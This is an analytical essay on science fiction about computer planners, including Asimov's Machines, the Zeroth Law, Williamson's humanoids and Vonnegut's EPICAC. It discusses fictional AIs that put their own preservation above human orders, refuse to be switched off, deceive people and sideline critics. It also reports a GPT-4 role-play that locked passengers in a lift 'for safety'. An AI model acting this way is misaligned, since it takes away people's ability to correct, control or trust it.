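# Fiction about computer-run economies and benevolent machine planners

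## What a machine planner has to do, and the first planning utopias

Fiction about computer-run economies is a branch of science fiction in which a *machine planner*, a computer or artificial mind, decides what an economy produces and who gets it, instead of leaving this to buying and selling in a market. A *planned economy* is any economy in which a plan sets production, whether people or machines draw it up. The best-known examples of the fiction date from 1950 onwards: Isaac Asimov's stories about the Machines and the computer Multivac, the communist future of the Soviet brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed*, Iain M. Banks's Culture novels and Francis Spufford's *Red Plenty*, which is about Soviet economists who attempted something similar in reality. These writers disagree about whether such an economy would be a good place to live. Economists had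 been arguing since 1920 about whether one could work, and a few novelists had tried to imagine one before electronic computers existed.

### A thousand tonnes of steel

Suppose a country has 1,000 tonnes of steel to spare this month and could use more tractors and more trams. A tractor takes 2 tonnes and a tram takes 10. The planner can have 500 tractors, or 100 trams, or any mix that satisfies

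2 × tractors + 10 × trams ≤ 1,000.

Even to write that line, the planner needs data on how much steel is in the depots and how much each factory's methods use. It also needs a way to compute a plan. This looks trivial here, but it gets harder once the tractors also need rubber, copper and welders that other industries want, and the steelworks needs coal from mines that need machines made of steel.

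The data alone can't determine which possible plan is best, so the planner also needs an *objective function*, a formula that scores and ranks plans. A tram uses as much steel as five tractors, so if the formula counts a tram as four tractors, the best plan is all tractors. If it counts a tram as six, the best plan is all trams. Farmers and commuters will therefore care who chose the number. Carrying out the plan also depends on welders turning up for work and managers reporting their stocks honestly.

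Four questions apply to every imagined economy from Bellamy's Boston to Banks's Culture. Can a planner compute the plan? Who sets its goal? Can people correct the planner? What is left for people to decide?

Two terms help with the middle pair. *Planner's alignment* is whether the planner pursues, and keeps pursuing, what the people it plans for want or need. A planner may start well and drift, or may keep to a goal that no longer suits anyone. *Correction* is the ability of people to inspect, overrule, change or switch off the planner. A planner can have one without the other. One that overrates trams is a minor problem if commuters and farmers can get the six changed to a four. One with excellent aims and no off switch works well until its aims go wrong, and then nobody can stop or change it.

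### The argument over prices, 1920 to 1967

The *socialist calculation debate* is about whether planners can run an economy rationally without market prices. Accounts of it usually begin with the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises in 1920, but Hodgson's *Some Limitations of the Socialist Calculation Debate* points to an earlier, largely forgotten critique of socialism by the German economist Albert Schäffle.

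Mises (1920) began *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* with a jibe at utopian writers, in whose books roast pigeons fly into the comrades' mouths. He conceded that a socialist administration might know exactly which goods people need most, and that choosing between 1,000 hectolitres of wine and 500 of oil is a matter of will, not calculation. The difficulty is in deciding how to use goods that nobody consumes directly. A proposed railway, for example, would make some transport cheaper but use up iron, coal, machines and hours of labour. To find out whether the saving exceeds the cost, the administration has to express all of these in one unit. In a market that unit is money, and prices exist because the owners of iron and coal trade with one another. Mises argued that abolishing private ownership of the means of production would abolish these prices too, leaving the planners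 "groping in the dark".

Mises made an exception, in theory, for an economy in which nothing changes, since it could keep repeating the arrangement it had inherited. He also granted that money prices miss some things. The accounts of a waterworks, for example, leave out the beauty of the waterfall it may spoil, so people have to weigh that directly. In the steel example, his objection therefore applies to the planner's choice between steel and aluminium for building the tram, not to the planner's decision about how much the tram is worth.

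The Polish economist Oskar Lange supplied the best-known socialist reply. By the 1930s two Italian economists, Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone, had shown that the right prices for a socialist economy are the solution to a large system of simultaneous equations, and Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins had objected that nobody could solve thousands of equations in practice. Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, proposed to find the prices by trial and error. The planners start with any set of prices, raise the price of a good when demand exceeds supply, lower it when supply exceeds demand, and repeat this until the gaps close. This finds the right prices without anyone solving the equations on paper, provided that each round brings prices nearer to balance, which Lange later acknowledged he had assumed.

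Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, shifted the objection from calculation to data. He argued that the problem would be one of pure logic if one mind had all the facts about wants and means, but no mind does. The facts are scattered among people such as the shipper who knows of a half-empty steamer or the manager who knows of an idle machine. Much of this knowledge cannot go into statistics, because statisticians lump together things that differ in place and quality. For example, a third of the steel recorded as "1,000 tonnes of steel" may be the wrong gauge for trams. Prices let people adjust without having all the facts. If someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of tin disappears, the price rises and tin users all over the world economise without knowing which of the two has happened. Hayek did not oppose planning as such, since he held that everybody plans. He saw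 the dispute as being over whether one authority should plan for the whole economy.

Lange returned to the subject in 1967, when electronic computers were in use. He wrote that if he were redoing his old essay, he would answer Hayek and Robbins, "so what's the trouble?" A computer could solve the equations in "less than a second". He now saw the market as a computing device from before electronics. He thought it was slow and liable to swing back and forth, and that every price change on the way to balance made some people richer and others poorer.

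Lange qualifies this large claim in the rest of his essay. Some economic processes, he wrote, are too complex for any computer, or would need machines too expensive to build, so markets must still handle them. Socialist countries already distributed consumer goods through markets, so the computer's forecasts would need to be confirmed by what shoppers actually bought. He was most confident about using computers for long-term investment, where he thought present prices were a poor guide and recommended mathematical programming, of which linear programming is the simplest kind. But someone must set an objective function before such a calculation can start. Lange gave the example of the fastest growth of national income over some period, but did not discuss who should choose the objective. A faster computer also doesn't answer Hayek's 1945 argument, because it can only solve equations using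 the information people enter, and Hayek argued that much of the necessary information never reaches those people.

### Boston, Mars and a room underground

Mises's jibe about pigeons is unfair to at least two novelists. In *Looking Backward* (1888), by the American Edward Bellamy, a Bostonian falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000, when the nation is the only employer and every citizen owes it some years of service in an industrial army. Officials estimate demand for staple goods as much as a year ahead. To staff the trades, they lengthen the hours of those that attract too many volunteers and shorten the hours of those that attract too few, so light and pleasant trades work the longest day and miners a very short one. This is close to the trial and error that Lange proposed almost fifty years later, with hours in place of money.

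Bellamy worries little about the plan's goal. When the visitor calls such an extension of government overwhelming, his host, Dr. Leete, asks whether the real public enemies are France, England and Germany, or hunger and cold. Bellamy does give some thought to how the plan can be corrected. In his Boston, citizens can petition for an article that officials doubt anyone needs, and the officials have to produce it if the petition guarantees enough buyers.

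Alexander Bogdanov, in *Red Star* (1908), describes the planning itself in far more detail. Bogdanov was one of the early organisers of the Bolshevik party. His narrator, a Russian revolutionary named Leonid, travels to a communist Mars and tours a machine factory, where he asks how the Martians organise production. His guide takes him to a small building whose black walls carry rows of white tables, and the Martian Menni explains them. The system works like this:

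1. The Institute of Statistics has agencies everywhere. They track the goods that enter and leave the stockpiles, the productivity of every enterprise and the changes in its workforce.
2. From these reports the Institute calculates what Mars must produce over a given period, and how many hours of labour that will take. It adds a safety margin, as high as 5 percent in vital branches such as food and clothing.
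3. For each kind of work it computes the gap between the labour available and the labour needed, and sends the result to every workplace.
4. Workers read the tables. Someone with an equal gift for two trades can pick the one with the greater shortage. In an hour several thousand people announce that they want to change jobs.
5. The Institute takes note of the moves and sends out new figures every hour.

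On the day of Leonid's visit, the machine-building industry has a daily surplus of 968,757 man-hours, 753 of them at this factory. Clothing is short of 392,685 hours, of which 21,380 call for experienced repairers of special machines, and footwear is short of 79,360. The Institute of Statistics is itself short of 3,078, so the planner in this chapter is at least partly an office staffed by people. HiLobrow's *Radium Age 100 (33)* (2015) credits Bogdanov's Mars with computers and "advanced cybernetic control", and Menni does speak of a "central statistical apparatus", but he never explains what does the calculations.

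Bogdanov's Martians have no wages or rationing. They take whatever they want from the stores, and Leonid asks whether this makes the statistics unreliable. Menni answers with the law of averages. One person may get through ten suits in ten days, but such variations cancel out among billions of people. For about a century after their revolution, the Martians had a compulsory working day, six hours at first, because production barely covered needs and the planners could not let people work where they pleased. They shortened it as technology improved, and dropped it in favour of free choice of work only when every branch had labour to spare.

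The tables express everything in hours of work, which is enough to move people between trades but would not solve Mises's railway problem. A Martian engineer who could save iron by using more labour, or the reverse, cannot learn from the tables which is scarcer. Hayek denied that the law of large numbers keeps an economy steady. He attributed the steadiness to people who make new arrangements every day, with one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver. Menni's reasoning probably holds for bread and suits. It is weaker for a spare part for the factory's giant hammer, since too few people need one for the irregularities to cancel out. Bogdanov saw some of these difficulties. His Martians admit that new inventions and exhausted mines make forecasting hard, and Menni calls the labour reserve the main strength of the system.

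The Martian plan is also not binding. "The statistics oblige no one", Menni explains. Most people at the factory work the equivalent of four to six Earth hours, but the man who runs the great hammer likes it so much that he stays for the whole operating day, about fifteen Earth hours, even though the industry has labour to spare. A doctor has warned him that exhaustion could bring on a fit of madness and draw him under the hammer, but no one does anything more to stop him. In later fiction, Le Guin's anarchists on the moon Anarres also rely on labour postings.

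Bogdanov does question the planners' good will toward outsiders. Mars is running out of resources and, as HiLobrow recounts, the Martians consider invading Earth or Venus. Leonid eventually kills one of those who threaten to colonise Earth. Bogdanov foreshadows this conflict on the voyage to Mars, when a Martian chemist dies saving Leonid's life and the mathematician Sterni cannot help comparing the value of the two lives. A planner may serve its own people faithfully and still endanger anyone whose welfare its objective function leaves out.

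According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Bogdanov, Alexander*, a reprint of the book in early 1918 may be why people came to think of it as the first authentic Soviet science fiction. The next reprint, in 1977, left out the episodes of free love. Kim Stanley Robinson acknowledged the book's influence by naming a character in *Red Mars* (1992) Arkady Bogdanov.

In "The Machine Stops" (1909), the English novelist E. M. Forster gave the whole job of planning to a machine. He wrote the story against H. G. Wells's *A Modern Utopia* (1905), in which benevolent technocrats run an orderly world with the help of a universal register of citizens. Forster's people live underground in sealed rooms, one to each person, with buttons that bring food, clothing and music. They meet almost entirely through the Machine, which transmits a general idea of a face but loses the finer expressions. Forster doesn't show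 how the Machine calculates, and for a long time it gives people what they ask for. Its weakness is in correcting faults, because each attendant knows only a small part of it and nobody understands the whole. When the music develops a fault, people complain, then get used to it. Later the repair apparatus itself needs repairing, and they have lost the skill to do it. The Machine runs down and almost everyone underground dies, including Kuno, a rebel who had seen the collapse coming. A few people survive on the surface. Kuno's mother fears that "some fool will start the Machine again, tomorrow", but Kuno, dying, is sure that nobody will.

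## Asimov's Machines run the world economy (1950)

In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", which appeared in June 1950 and closes the collection *I, Robot*, the planning machines work so well that nobody can tell any longer what they are doing, whereas Forster's Machine kills almost everyone when it breaks down. The story is nearly all conversation. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator and head of Earth's government, has noticed some small faults in the economy. He visits the officials in charge of its four regions, then goes through his notes with Susan Calvin, a "robopsychologist" who has spent her career explaining why robots behave as they do.

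The planners are four computers called the Machines. They count as robots because they obey the Three Laws that engineers in Asimov's fiction build into every robot brain. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second makes it obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third makes it protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *laws of robotics*, Asimov credited the magazine editor John W. Campbell with formulating the laws in a conversation in December 1940, while Campbell thought they were already implicit in Asimov's early stories. Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, quotes Asimov explaining that he had grown tired of plots in which a robot destroys its creator, and wanted robots that were machines designed by engineers.

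### Twenty thousand tons of surplus steel

By 2052 each Machine plans for one region. The East has 1.7 billion people, the Tropics 500 million, Europe 300 million, and the North, which joins North America to the former Soviet Union, 800 million. The Machines work out where factories should stand, forecast demand and labour, and check engineers' calculations. Companies still compete, pay wages and go bankrupt, but they generally do what the Machines advise. Byerley thinks this has made the quarrel over who owns the means of production obsolete, because the best use of a steelworks is the one the Machine has calculated, whoever owns it. He says everyone on Earth knows there will be no unemployment, overproduction or shortages, and he believes this has ended war.

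The faults are tiny. World Steel has produced 20,000 long tons too much, which the world would use up within a few days. The Mexican Canal is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain have fallen behind since the spring, and a food plant at Tientsin in China is laying men off. In the East, waste from misjudged supply or demand has risen from about a thousandth of one percent of turnover in the Machine's first years to just under a tenth of one percent, an increase of up to a hundredfold. Either figure would be very low for a real planned economy. Ching Hso-lin, who administers the region, expects more mistakes as the business becomes more complicated. Under the Machine, the East has expanded its yeast industry twentyfold, to some two thousand strains, each of which needs its own diet and goes in and out of fashion with consumers.

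Byerley can't leave it there, because the experts have told him that mistakes should not happen at all. He considers three explanations.

Vincent Silver, director of research at the company that builds the Machines, says they cannot be out of order because they correct themselves. When Byerley asks him to check anyway, Silver says that no human could. A team of mathematicians spent several years designing one brain, used it to design a more complicated one, and continued this way through ten steps. Byerley therefore has only Silver's word that the Machines cannot err. He then gives the Machine its own decision about steel and what actually happened, and asks it to explain the difference. It answers, "The matter admits of no explanation."

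Somebody might be feeding the Machines false data. Hiram Mackenzie, who runs the North, says they would detect a false figure because it would disagree with all the others. If someone told the Machine to plan Iowa's farming for an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit, it would refuse to answer. To fool it, a liar would have to invent a whole set of consistent figures. This is a reasonable defence against crude fraud, but the Machine would also reject a true report of a freakishly cold July.

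Mackenzie also concedes that some knowledge never reaches the Machine. Experienced cotton buyers pull a tuft from a bale, feel it, listen to it crackle, perhaps touch it with the tongue, and assign it to one of about a dozen classes. Neither they nor the textile chemists can explain how they do this, so there is no data to give the Machine. Hayek had made a similar point about scattered, unrecorded knowledge five years earlier. Asimov deals with the problem by letting the buyers keep their jobs. Lincoln Ngoma, who runs the Tropics, recalls a cruder gap in the data. Work in Mexico once fell short because there were too few women nearby, and nobody had thought to give the Machine data about sex.

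That leaves the possibility that people get good answers and ignore them. Byerley traces one fault after another to members of the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who resent being the Machine's "office-boy". Five directors of World Steel belong to it. So do Francisco Villafranca, the canal's engineer, at least one of the men concerned with the Almaden mines, and Rama Vrasayana, whose iodine plant in the East has gone bankrupt. Byerley concludes that they are disobeying the Machines to destroy public faith in them. He plans to outlaw the Society, remove its members from responsible posts and make future applicants swear that they do not belong.

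### Why disobedience doesn't work

Calvin tells him that the plan will fail because it wrongly assumes people can disobey the Machines in a way that matters. Every act of disobedience becomes data for the Machines' next calculation.

Suppose a Machine wants 100 tonnes of steel from a manager who always makes 10 percent less than he is told. If it orders 100, it gets 90. So it orders 111, and he makes 99.9. In general,

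order = target ÷ (1 − shortfall),

where the shortfall is the fraction by which he habitually falls short. If he becomes bolder and cuts 20 percent, the Machine orders 125 and again gets its 100. The manager believes that he has struck a blow for human independence, and the plan goes ahead to the tonne.

A clerk with a ledger could make this correction, but it works only if the manager's defiance is regular and his output still varies with the order. If he makes 90 tonnes whatever anyone tells him, no order will produce 100. If he discovers that the Machine pads his orders, he can cut deeper, and the Machine then has to predict how he will react to its adjustments. Calvin assumes that it can judge exactly how far and in what direction each executive will stray, which would require it to model managers as accurately as it models the climate.

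If Calvin is right, the Machine's orders no longer state its plan. It fits the figure 111 to one man's expected response, and an inspector who read that figure would learn nothing about the real target. Bogdanov's Institute of Statistics also used people's choices to update its figures, but it posted true figures and let the workers decide. The Machines, as Calvin describes them, allow for people's choices in advance so that the choices make no difference.

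This also settles Byerley's puzzle, at least to Calvin's satisfaction. A Machine that allows for disobedience would not let it cause a steel surplus. If the Machines can't err, receive false data or be hampered by disobedience, they must have intended the faults.

### From the First Law to self-preservation

Calvin reasons that the Machines work for no single person, so they have to read the First Law more broadly: "No Machine may harm humanity; or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm." She thinks economic dislocation harms humanity more than anything else, and that its most likely future cause would be the destruction of the Machines. They therefore put their own preservation first, for humanity's sake. Because the Society for Humanity threatens them, they are easing its members out of positions where they could do damage.

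Self-preservation ranks last among the Three Laws, yet the Machines now put it first, though no one has changed the Laws' wording. This follows mainly from the clause about inaction. It gives a planner that could otherwise do nothing a duty to prevent all harm to humanity, and so a reason to manage everything, including its critics. The argument for self-preservation also grows stronger as people come to rely on the Machines, because losing them would do more harm. Yet Ngoma tells Byerley that the Tropics could do without their Machine, perhaps more slowly and less well. If he is right, losing the Machines would harm humanity less than Calvin supposes.

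She stresses that the Machines are gentle and may hurt people only minimally, and only to save a greater number. Vrasayana lost his plant when a more efficient competitor opened in the same city and the Machine failed to warn him, but he now works there as an engineer with less responsibility and pay. The company that ran Almaden is selling out to a group of Spaniards. The directors of World Steel will lose control of the industry.

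Villafranca's case is worse than Calvin admits. A cave-in delayed his canal, and a check of his calculations showed that he had ignored the effect of heavy rain. He protested that the Machine had given him a different answer the first time and that he had followed it faithfully. "Well, he wasn't going to blame himself, was he?" Ngoma says. If Calvin's theory is correct, Villafranca was telling the truth, and the Machine gave him a bad figure, let a cutting collapse, produced the right figure afterwards, and left him to take the blame. Ngoma remembers that nobody died, but a planner that deliberately causes cave-ins risks the diggers' lives.

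The Machines refuse to explain because of the same law. They must not make people unhappy, and people would be unhappy, and their pride would suffer, if they knew that the Machines were steering their future instead of just answering questions. Banks's Minds, the artificial intelligences that run the Culture, also deceive people for their own good.

Byerley can do little with this information. Calvin predicts that he will be hampered at every turn if he moves against the Society, even though he wants to protect the Machines. The Second Law does not guarantee that people can switch a Machine off. Clarke points out that a robot would generally have to obey an order to destroy itself, but that in several of Asimov's stories it need not obey if doing so would lead to human harm. A Machine that believes its loss would wreck the economy can therefore refuse to be switched off without breaking the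 Laws. People can correct a Machine only while it agrees that they are not making a harmful mistake, so they may be unable to correct it when it is wrong, which is when they would most need to.

Calvin has little evidence for any of this. When Byerley first asks for help, she says her method is virtually useless because the Machines lack personality, which leaves the Laws little room to interact. By the end of the evening she is using that method to explain the fate of the world, and when he objects she calls her conclusion a guess based on a lifetime's experience. She even treats the Machine's silence as support. The pattern of ruined Society members needs explaining, and her theory fits it, but only if the reader already accepts Silver's word that the Machines make no mistakes. Ching's more mundane theory, that a much larger economy goes wrong more often, accounts for the waste in the East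 without a conspiracy.

### "How horrible!"

Byerley protests that, if Calvin is right, humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces that it did not understand. Now, she says, at least the Machines understand them. Byerley calls this "horrible"; Calvin says, "Perhaps how wonderful!" Her comparison overlooks the fact that the Machines, unlike climate and war, single out the people who object to them.

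Readers disagree about how Asimov views the Machines' rule. In *Perfect Servants*, Stoddard (2006) reads the story as Asimov's defence of the planned economy. He thinks Asimov treats the executives who want economic freedom as parasites, whom the Machines humanely neutralise, and presents robots as the computing power that would make socialism work. According to a March 2026 rereading in Deseret News, Asimov stops at the two exclamations and leaves the choice to the reader. The fan site Asimov Reviews finds the whole picture marked by ennui and helplessness, if not despair.

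Much of the text supports Stoddard. Asimov gives the Machines' opponents selfish motives and light punishments, and the alternative in the background is atomic war. Byerley's remedy, a ban and an oath, is harsher than what the Machines do. But the economy in the story isn't socialist in any ordinary sense. It has private companies and bankruptcies, and Byerley says that both Adam Smith and Karl Marx had to adapt and "ended in almost the same place". Calvin is also biased in favor of robots, telling the reporter who narrates the book that they are "a cleaner better breed than we are".

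In "Evidence", the story just before this one, she says that a robot would make the best possible ruler because it would be incapable of tyranny or corruption. She adds that it would step down after a decent term, because people would be hurt to learn that a robot had governed them. She is talking to Byerley, a politician whose opponents accuse him of being a robot, and she later tells the reporter that she thinks he was one. Byerley is therefore probably a machine ruling in secret, even though he finds secret rule by machines horrible and she, a human, finds it wonderful.

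Asimov seems to lean towards Calvin, who gets the last word, but he does not let her prove her case. Her most worrying remarks concern the Machines' goal. She does not know what humanity's ultimate good is. It might be a farming world with fewer people, complete urbanisation, a caste society, or anarchy. "Only the Machines know", she says, and they are taking everyone there, preferably without telling them. Nobody living through the change to a caste society could tell whether the Machines had found the best future for humanity or had gone badly wrong. Madame Szegeczowska, who runs Europe, has already noticed something similar. The Machine can only tell her to do what is best for Europe, which has turned out to mean living as an economic appendage of the North. She accepts this, though Europeans do not seem to have voted on it.

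### The Zeroth Law

Calvin's broader First Law returned thirty-five years later in *Robots and Empire* (1985), where the humanlike robot Daneel suspects that some law must stand above the other three. Fandomania's *The Fourth Robot Novel* traces his idea to the dying words of his friend Elijah Baley, a human detective. Daneel calls it the *Zeroth Law*: a robot may not harm humanity or, through inaction, let humanity come to harm. The wording is close to Calvin's, but every other law now explicitly gives way to it. A robot may therefore injure a human being if humanity's welfare requires it, and the harm no longer has to be minimal, as it did for Calvin.

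Daneel's companion Giskard, a robot that can read and adjust minds, soon acts on the new law. He finds a man about to carry out a scheme that will slowly make the Earth uninhabitable, and lets him proceed. Giskard has decided that this will serve humanity by driving it out into the galaxy, according to Asimov Wiki's *R. Giskard Reventlov*. He has not consulted the people of Earth, who would have had good reason to object. His brain then fails because he cannot be certain that he was right.

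In *Foundation and Earth* (1986) Daneel, by now many thousands of years old, admits that the Zeroth Law solved the robots' problem only in theory. A robot can estimate an injury to a human being, who is a concrete object, but humanity is an abstraction, and the robots could never decide what would injure it. As in the steel example, they had orders to serve the public but no number for the worth of a tram. Daneel's solution is to join everything in the galaxy into a single living organism, which could be hurt or helped as one body is. He relies on the judgement of a human traveller, Golan Trevize, to approve the plan.

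Calvin's Machines faced the same difficulty but showed no sign of Giskard's doubts. She supposed that they knew the answer because they had far more facts than people do. But facts about yeast and steel don't determine how many livelihoods, or how much freedom, it is worth losing for a more stable economy. Asimov Reviews notes that the Machines are hard to fit into Asimov's later history of the future, which has no Machine-run Earth, and supposes that they eventually turned themselves off for humanity's good.

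### The Three Laws and their critics

Clarke used Asimov's fiction as a thought experiment in design, to test whether the Laws could control real machines. His main complaint is that the Laws' wording does not settle what a robot should do. In one story, a robot told to pull a bar "firmly" bends it, because a firm pull for a robot is far too strong for the bar. In another, a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm and tells people whatever they want to hear. Anyone who gives a robot a narrow definition of "human" can also exclude whomever they like from the First Law's protection.

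Asimov knew the Laws could fail and used their failures as plots. Clarke quotes him saying that the Laws had just enough ambiguity to supply the conflicts he needed, and that he could always find a new angle in their 61 words. *I, Robot* makes more sense as a collection of ways simple rules can go wrong than as a proposal. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) calls the Laws a narrative device rather than a practical solution, but it still tries to express them mathematically. It begins with an agent whose only preference is that another agent not come to harm. Such an agent has no reason of its own ever to leave the other alone, which is roughly the problem with the Machines.

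Even with better definitions, a robot would still need judgement. Clarke gives the example of Robbie, the nursemaid robot in Asimov's first robot story, who snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. Strictly speaking, he has hurt her, but he would have been useless if he had hesitated. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach asks in Deseret News how a robot could tell whether someone holding a knife over a fallen soldier is a combatant, a noncombatant or a medic. People find such cases hard too, and all rules need interpreting, so it is a little unfair to blame the Laws for the difficulty.

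That is the starting point of *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes a dialogue with OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The model was told to play a robot lift operator that follows Asimov's Laws, and it decided to shut the doors and lock a couple inside to keep them safe. One conversation with a model from 2023 is little evidence of how often this would happen, but it is a fair example of the First Law overriding what the passengers want. The paper proposes refining ambiguous rules and constraining how a model may interpret them, and notes that courts already have something similar in appeals.

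Refining the rules in 2052, for example by stating that "human being" does not mean "humanity", might have helped but would not have been enough, because nobody could have checked how a brain ten generations of design removed from its makers applied the new wording. An appeal would have been more useful to Villafranca. He did in effect ask for one, and the officials settled the matter by consulting the Machine.

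Researchers still give language models the Laws to follow or to judge by. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) includes the original three Laws and the version with the Zeroth Law among its constitutions for robots. In *Emergent Alignment* (2026), a model reads a question and an answer and classifies the answer in one word as ethical, neutral or non-ethical under the Three Laws. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) compares models' judgements of what a robot should do with people's judgements, on a set of test cases named ASIMOV, and tests how much a written constitution improves the match. Byerley could ask the Machine about its steel decision, but he could not make such a comparison because he had no independent way to work out the right decision.

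## Guardian computers that fail, tire or smother (1947 to 1975)

Three years before Calvin called the Machines' rule wonderful, the American writer Jack Williamson described a similar rule as a calamity. His story "With Folded Hands" appeared in July 1947 in Astounding Science Fiction, which John W. Campbell edited. Over the next three decades, Kurt Vonnegut and Asimov himself also wrote stories that raised doubts about benevolent machines. The stories variously traced the trouble to the planner's goal, its data, its own wants and the people around it.

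### The humanoids' Prime Directive

Williamson's hero, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in the town of Two Rivers. One afternoon he finds a new shop staffed by small black robots called humanoids. A single brain on the distant planet Wing IV controls them all, and their Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm."

The humanoids take over the town's economy without threatening anyone. They offer every household a free trial and ask business owners to sign over their property in exchange for service. One of Underhill's salesmen gets a humanoid and quits, because it tells him he doesn't have to work any more. A customer who bought an android last week wants her money back. The bank, impressed by the humanoids' assets, refuses Underhill another loan. He won't sign over his property, but he soon has very little left.

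When Underhill runs a red light, a humanoid explains that driving is too dangerous for people and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. The same reasoning applies to almost anything. Underhill enjoys carpentry, and one evening he mends the kitchen door. If the job carried a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury, he would weigh that against the pleasure of the work and pick up the hammer. A planner whose objective function counted only harm, with a serious injury as −1, would score his carpentry at −0.000001 and a humanoid's at 0, so it would take the hammer away however much he liked using it. The Kirkus review of *The Humanoids* describes a life in which anything dangerous, exciting or new is forbidden.

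The humanoids also promise happiness, but when they notice that people are miserable, they treat the misery as a defect in the person. As Stoddard explains, they operate on the brains of people who resist, and remove both the impulse to rebel and the memory of having rebelled. Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to be their inventor. He tries to destroy the brain on Wing IV, fails, and wakes from an operation full of praise for the humanoids. Underhill, afraid that they will operate on him too, then assures them that he is perfectly happy. Because people have reason to fear the operation, the humanoids can't find out whether they are happy by asking them.

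The fault lies in the humanoids' goal, the Prime Directive. Stoddard observes that it makes the same basic points as Asimov's Three Laws, though it doesn't explicitly mention self-preservation. It names obedience before protection, but the humanoids rank protection first, as Asimov's robots do. When Underhill shouts at one to get out, it waits for him to calm down and puts the contract on his desk.

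Williamson wrote the story after the atomic bombings of Japan. azurecurve's *The Humanoid Touch* quotes his concern that well-meant inventions might prove disastrous in the long run. The Libertarian Futurist Society gave the story its 2018 Hall of Fame award for classic fiction, and Stoddard's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* is the society's appreciation of it. The story's appeal to libertarians is easy to see, although the humanoids take over Two Rivers by commercial means, with a better product, free trials and contracts.

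### EPICAC sets the quotas

The planning computer in Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952) causes misery. The novel is set in the United States ten years after another world war, and the computer, EPICAC XIV, fills much of Carlsbad Caverns. It decides how many refrigerators, door knobs and packs of cards the country and its customers can have, and at what price. It also decides how many engineers and managers the economy needs, and which intelligence scores separate useful people from useless ones. At the works in Ilium, New York, welding machines make refrigerator backs until they have filled their order, then stop until headquarters sends another.

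Halyard, the official who shows the computer to a visiting Shah, says it is "dead right about everything", and Vonnegut gives little reason to doubt him where goods are concerned. Asimov's cotton buyers kept their jobs because they could not explain their skill, but Vonnegut's engineers don't need an explanation. They once taped the movements of Rudy Hertz, the best machinist in his shop, as he made a motor shaft on his lathe, and copies of the tape now run fifty lathes. The tape can't adjust as the lathes wear out, so more of the shafts are faulty, but Paul Proteus, who manages the works, guesses that waste is still only a tenth of what it was under human control. A machine can evidently copy some skills that nobody can put into words, provided that the job stays the same.

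Most people in Ilium live across the river from the works. According to EBSCO's *Player Piano by Kurt Vonnegut*, the state supports them with pensions or make-work, and without jobs or purpose they feel their lives are meaningless. EPICAC has not miscalculated. If it can get the same number of refrigerators from 1,000 workers or from 10, and labour enters the plan only as a cost, it should choose the 10. It would choose differently only if its objective function also counted a job's value to the person who does it. If labour were counted only as a cost, Bogdanov's hammer operator, who stays at work all day because he loves it, would be among the first to lose his job.

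The cause is therefore a goal that leaves something out, and voters have no way to put it in. They elect a president, Jonathan Lynn, who reads speeches other people wrote. Halyard reflects that politics and government "lived side by side, but touched almost nowhere". The Shah is the only visitor who questions EPICAC's purpose. He kneels and asks the machine an ancient riddle, gets a hum in reply, and calls it a false god. Lynn objects that he should have used the keyboard. Later the Shah wants to ask EPICAC what people are for.

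Vonnegut faults the displaced workers too. Bud Calhoun, a gifted engineer, loses his job to a gadget he invented to do it. The workers eventually revolt and smash the machines in Ilium, but people soon start repairing them because they enjoy the work, and a cheerful crowd fixes a soft-drink dispenser. Forster's Kuno, by contrast, died certain that nobody would start the Machine again.

### Multivac and the single voter

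Asimov expressed second thoughts about guardian computers in a loose series of stories about Multivac, a giant computer whose history changes from one story to the next. Inventaire's *Franchise* describes "Franchise" (1955) as his first story to treat computers as computers rather than immobile robots. The difference matters because Asimov built the First Law into the Machines of 1950 but did not give Multivac that protection.

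In "Franchise", Multivac works out whom the electorate would choose. According to TV Tropes' *Franchise*, the election is on 4 November 2008 and the voter is Norman Muller, a department store clerk in Indiana. Multivac has picked him to stand for the whole country. It asks him questions that mostly have no obvious connection with politics, including one about the price of eggs, and he never says whom he prefers. An old man in his family remembers when everyone voted. He explains that computers first predicted results from the early returns, then needed fewer and fewer votes until they needed only one.

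One voter can't tell a pollster much. In an evenly divided electorate, the typical error of a random sample is

error = √(0.25 ÷ number of people asked),

which is about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 people and 50 points for one person. Nearly everything Multivac knows about the country must therefore come from data it already holds, and Muller supplies a final adjustment. It may well get the answer right. But if its model of the voters drifted away from what they really wanted, nobody would find out, because there is no longer a full count to compare it with.

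Here people are the cause, because they gradually gave up a way to correct their government. Elections let voters tell a government what they want and also remove it, whatever anyone predicted. Muller doesn't want the job at first, but he ends the day proud of having exercised his rights.

### "I want to die"

In Asimov's *All the Troubles of the World* (1958), Multivac directs the Earth's economy. It also holds a file on each of four billion people and predicts every morning who is likely to commit a crime. At eighteen, citizens give it their innermost thoughts and most secret deeds. An official warns them not to lie, since a false answer won't fit the pattern of the others. Mackenzie defended the Machines with the same argument. In return, anyone can walk into a booth and ask for help. The Corrections Departments deal with people, and there seems to be no department for correcting Multivac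 itself. Multivac has almost wiped out serious crime, and the authorities plan to have it work on disease next.

Multivac reports a 12.3 percent chance of a crime worse than murder, and names Joseph Manners of Baltimore. Ali Othman, a senior civil servant, keeps the report from his elected chief because he thinks the chief would only get in the way. The probability rises to 17.3 percent after Othman puts Manners under observation and then house arrest, and to 22.4 percent after he has Manners taken into custody.

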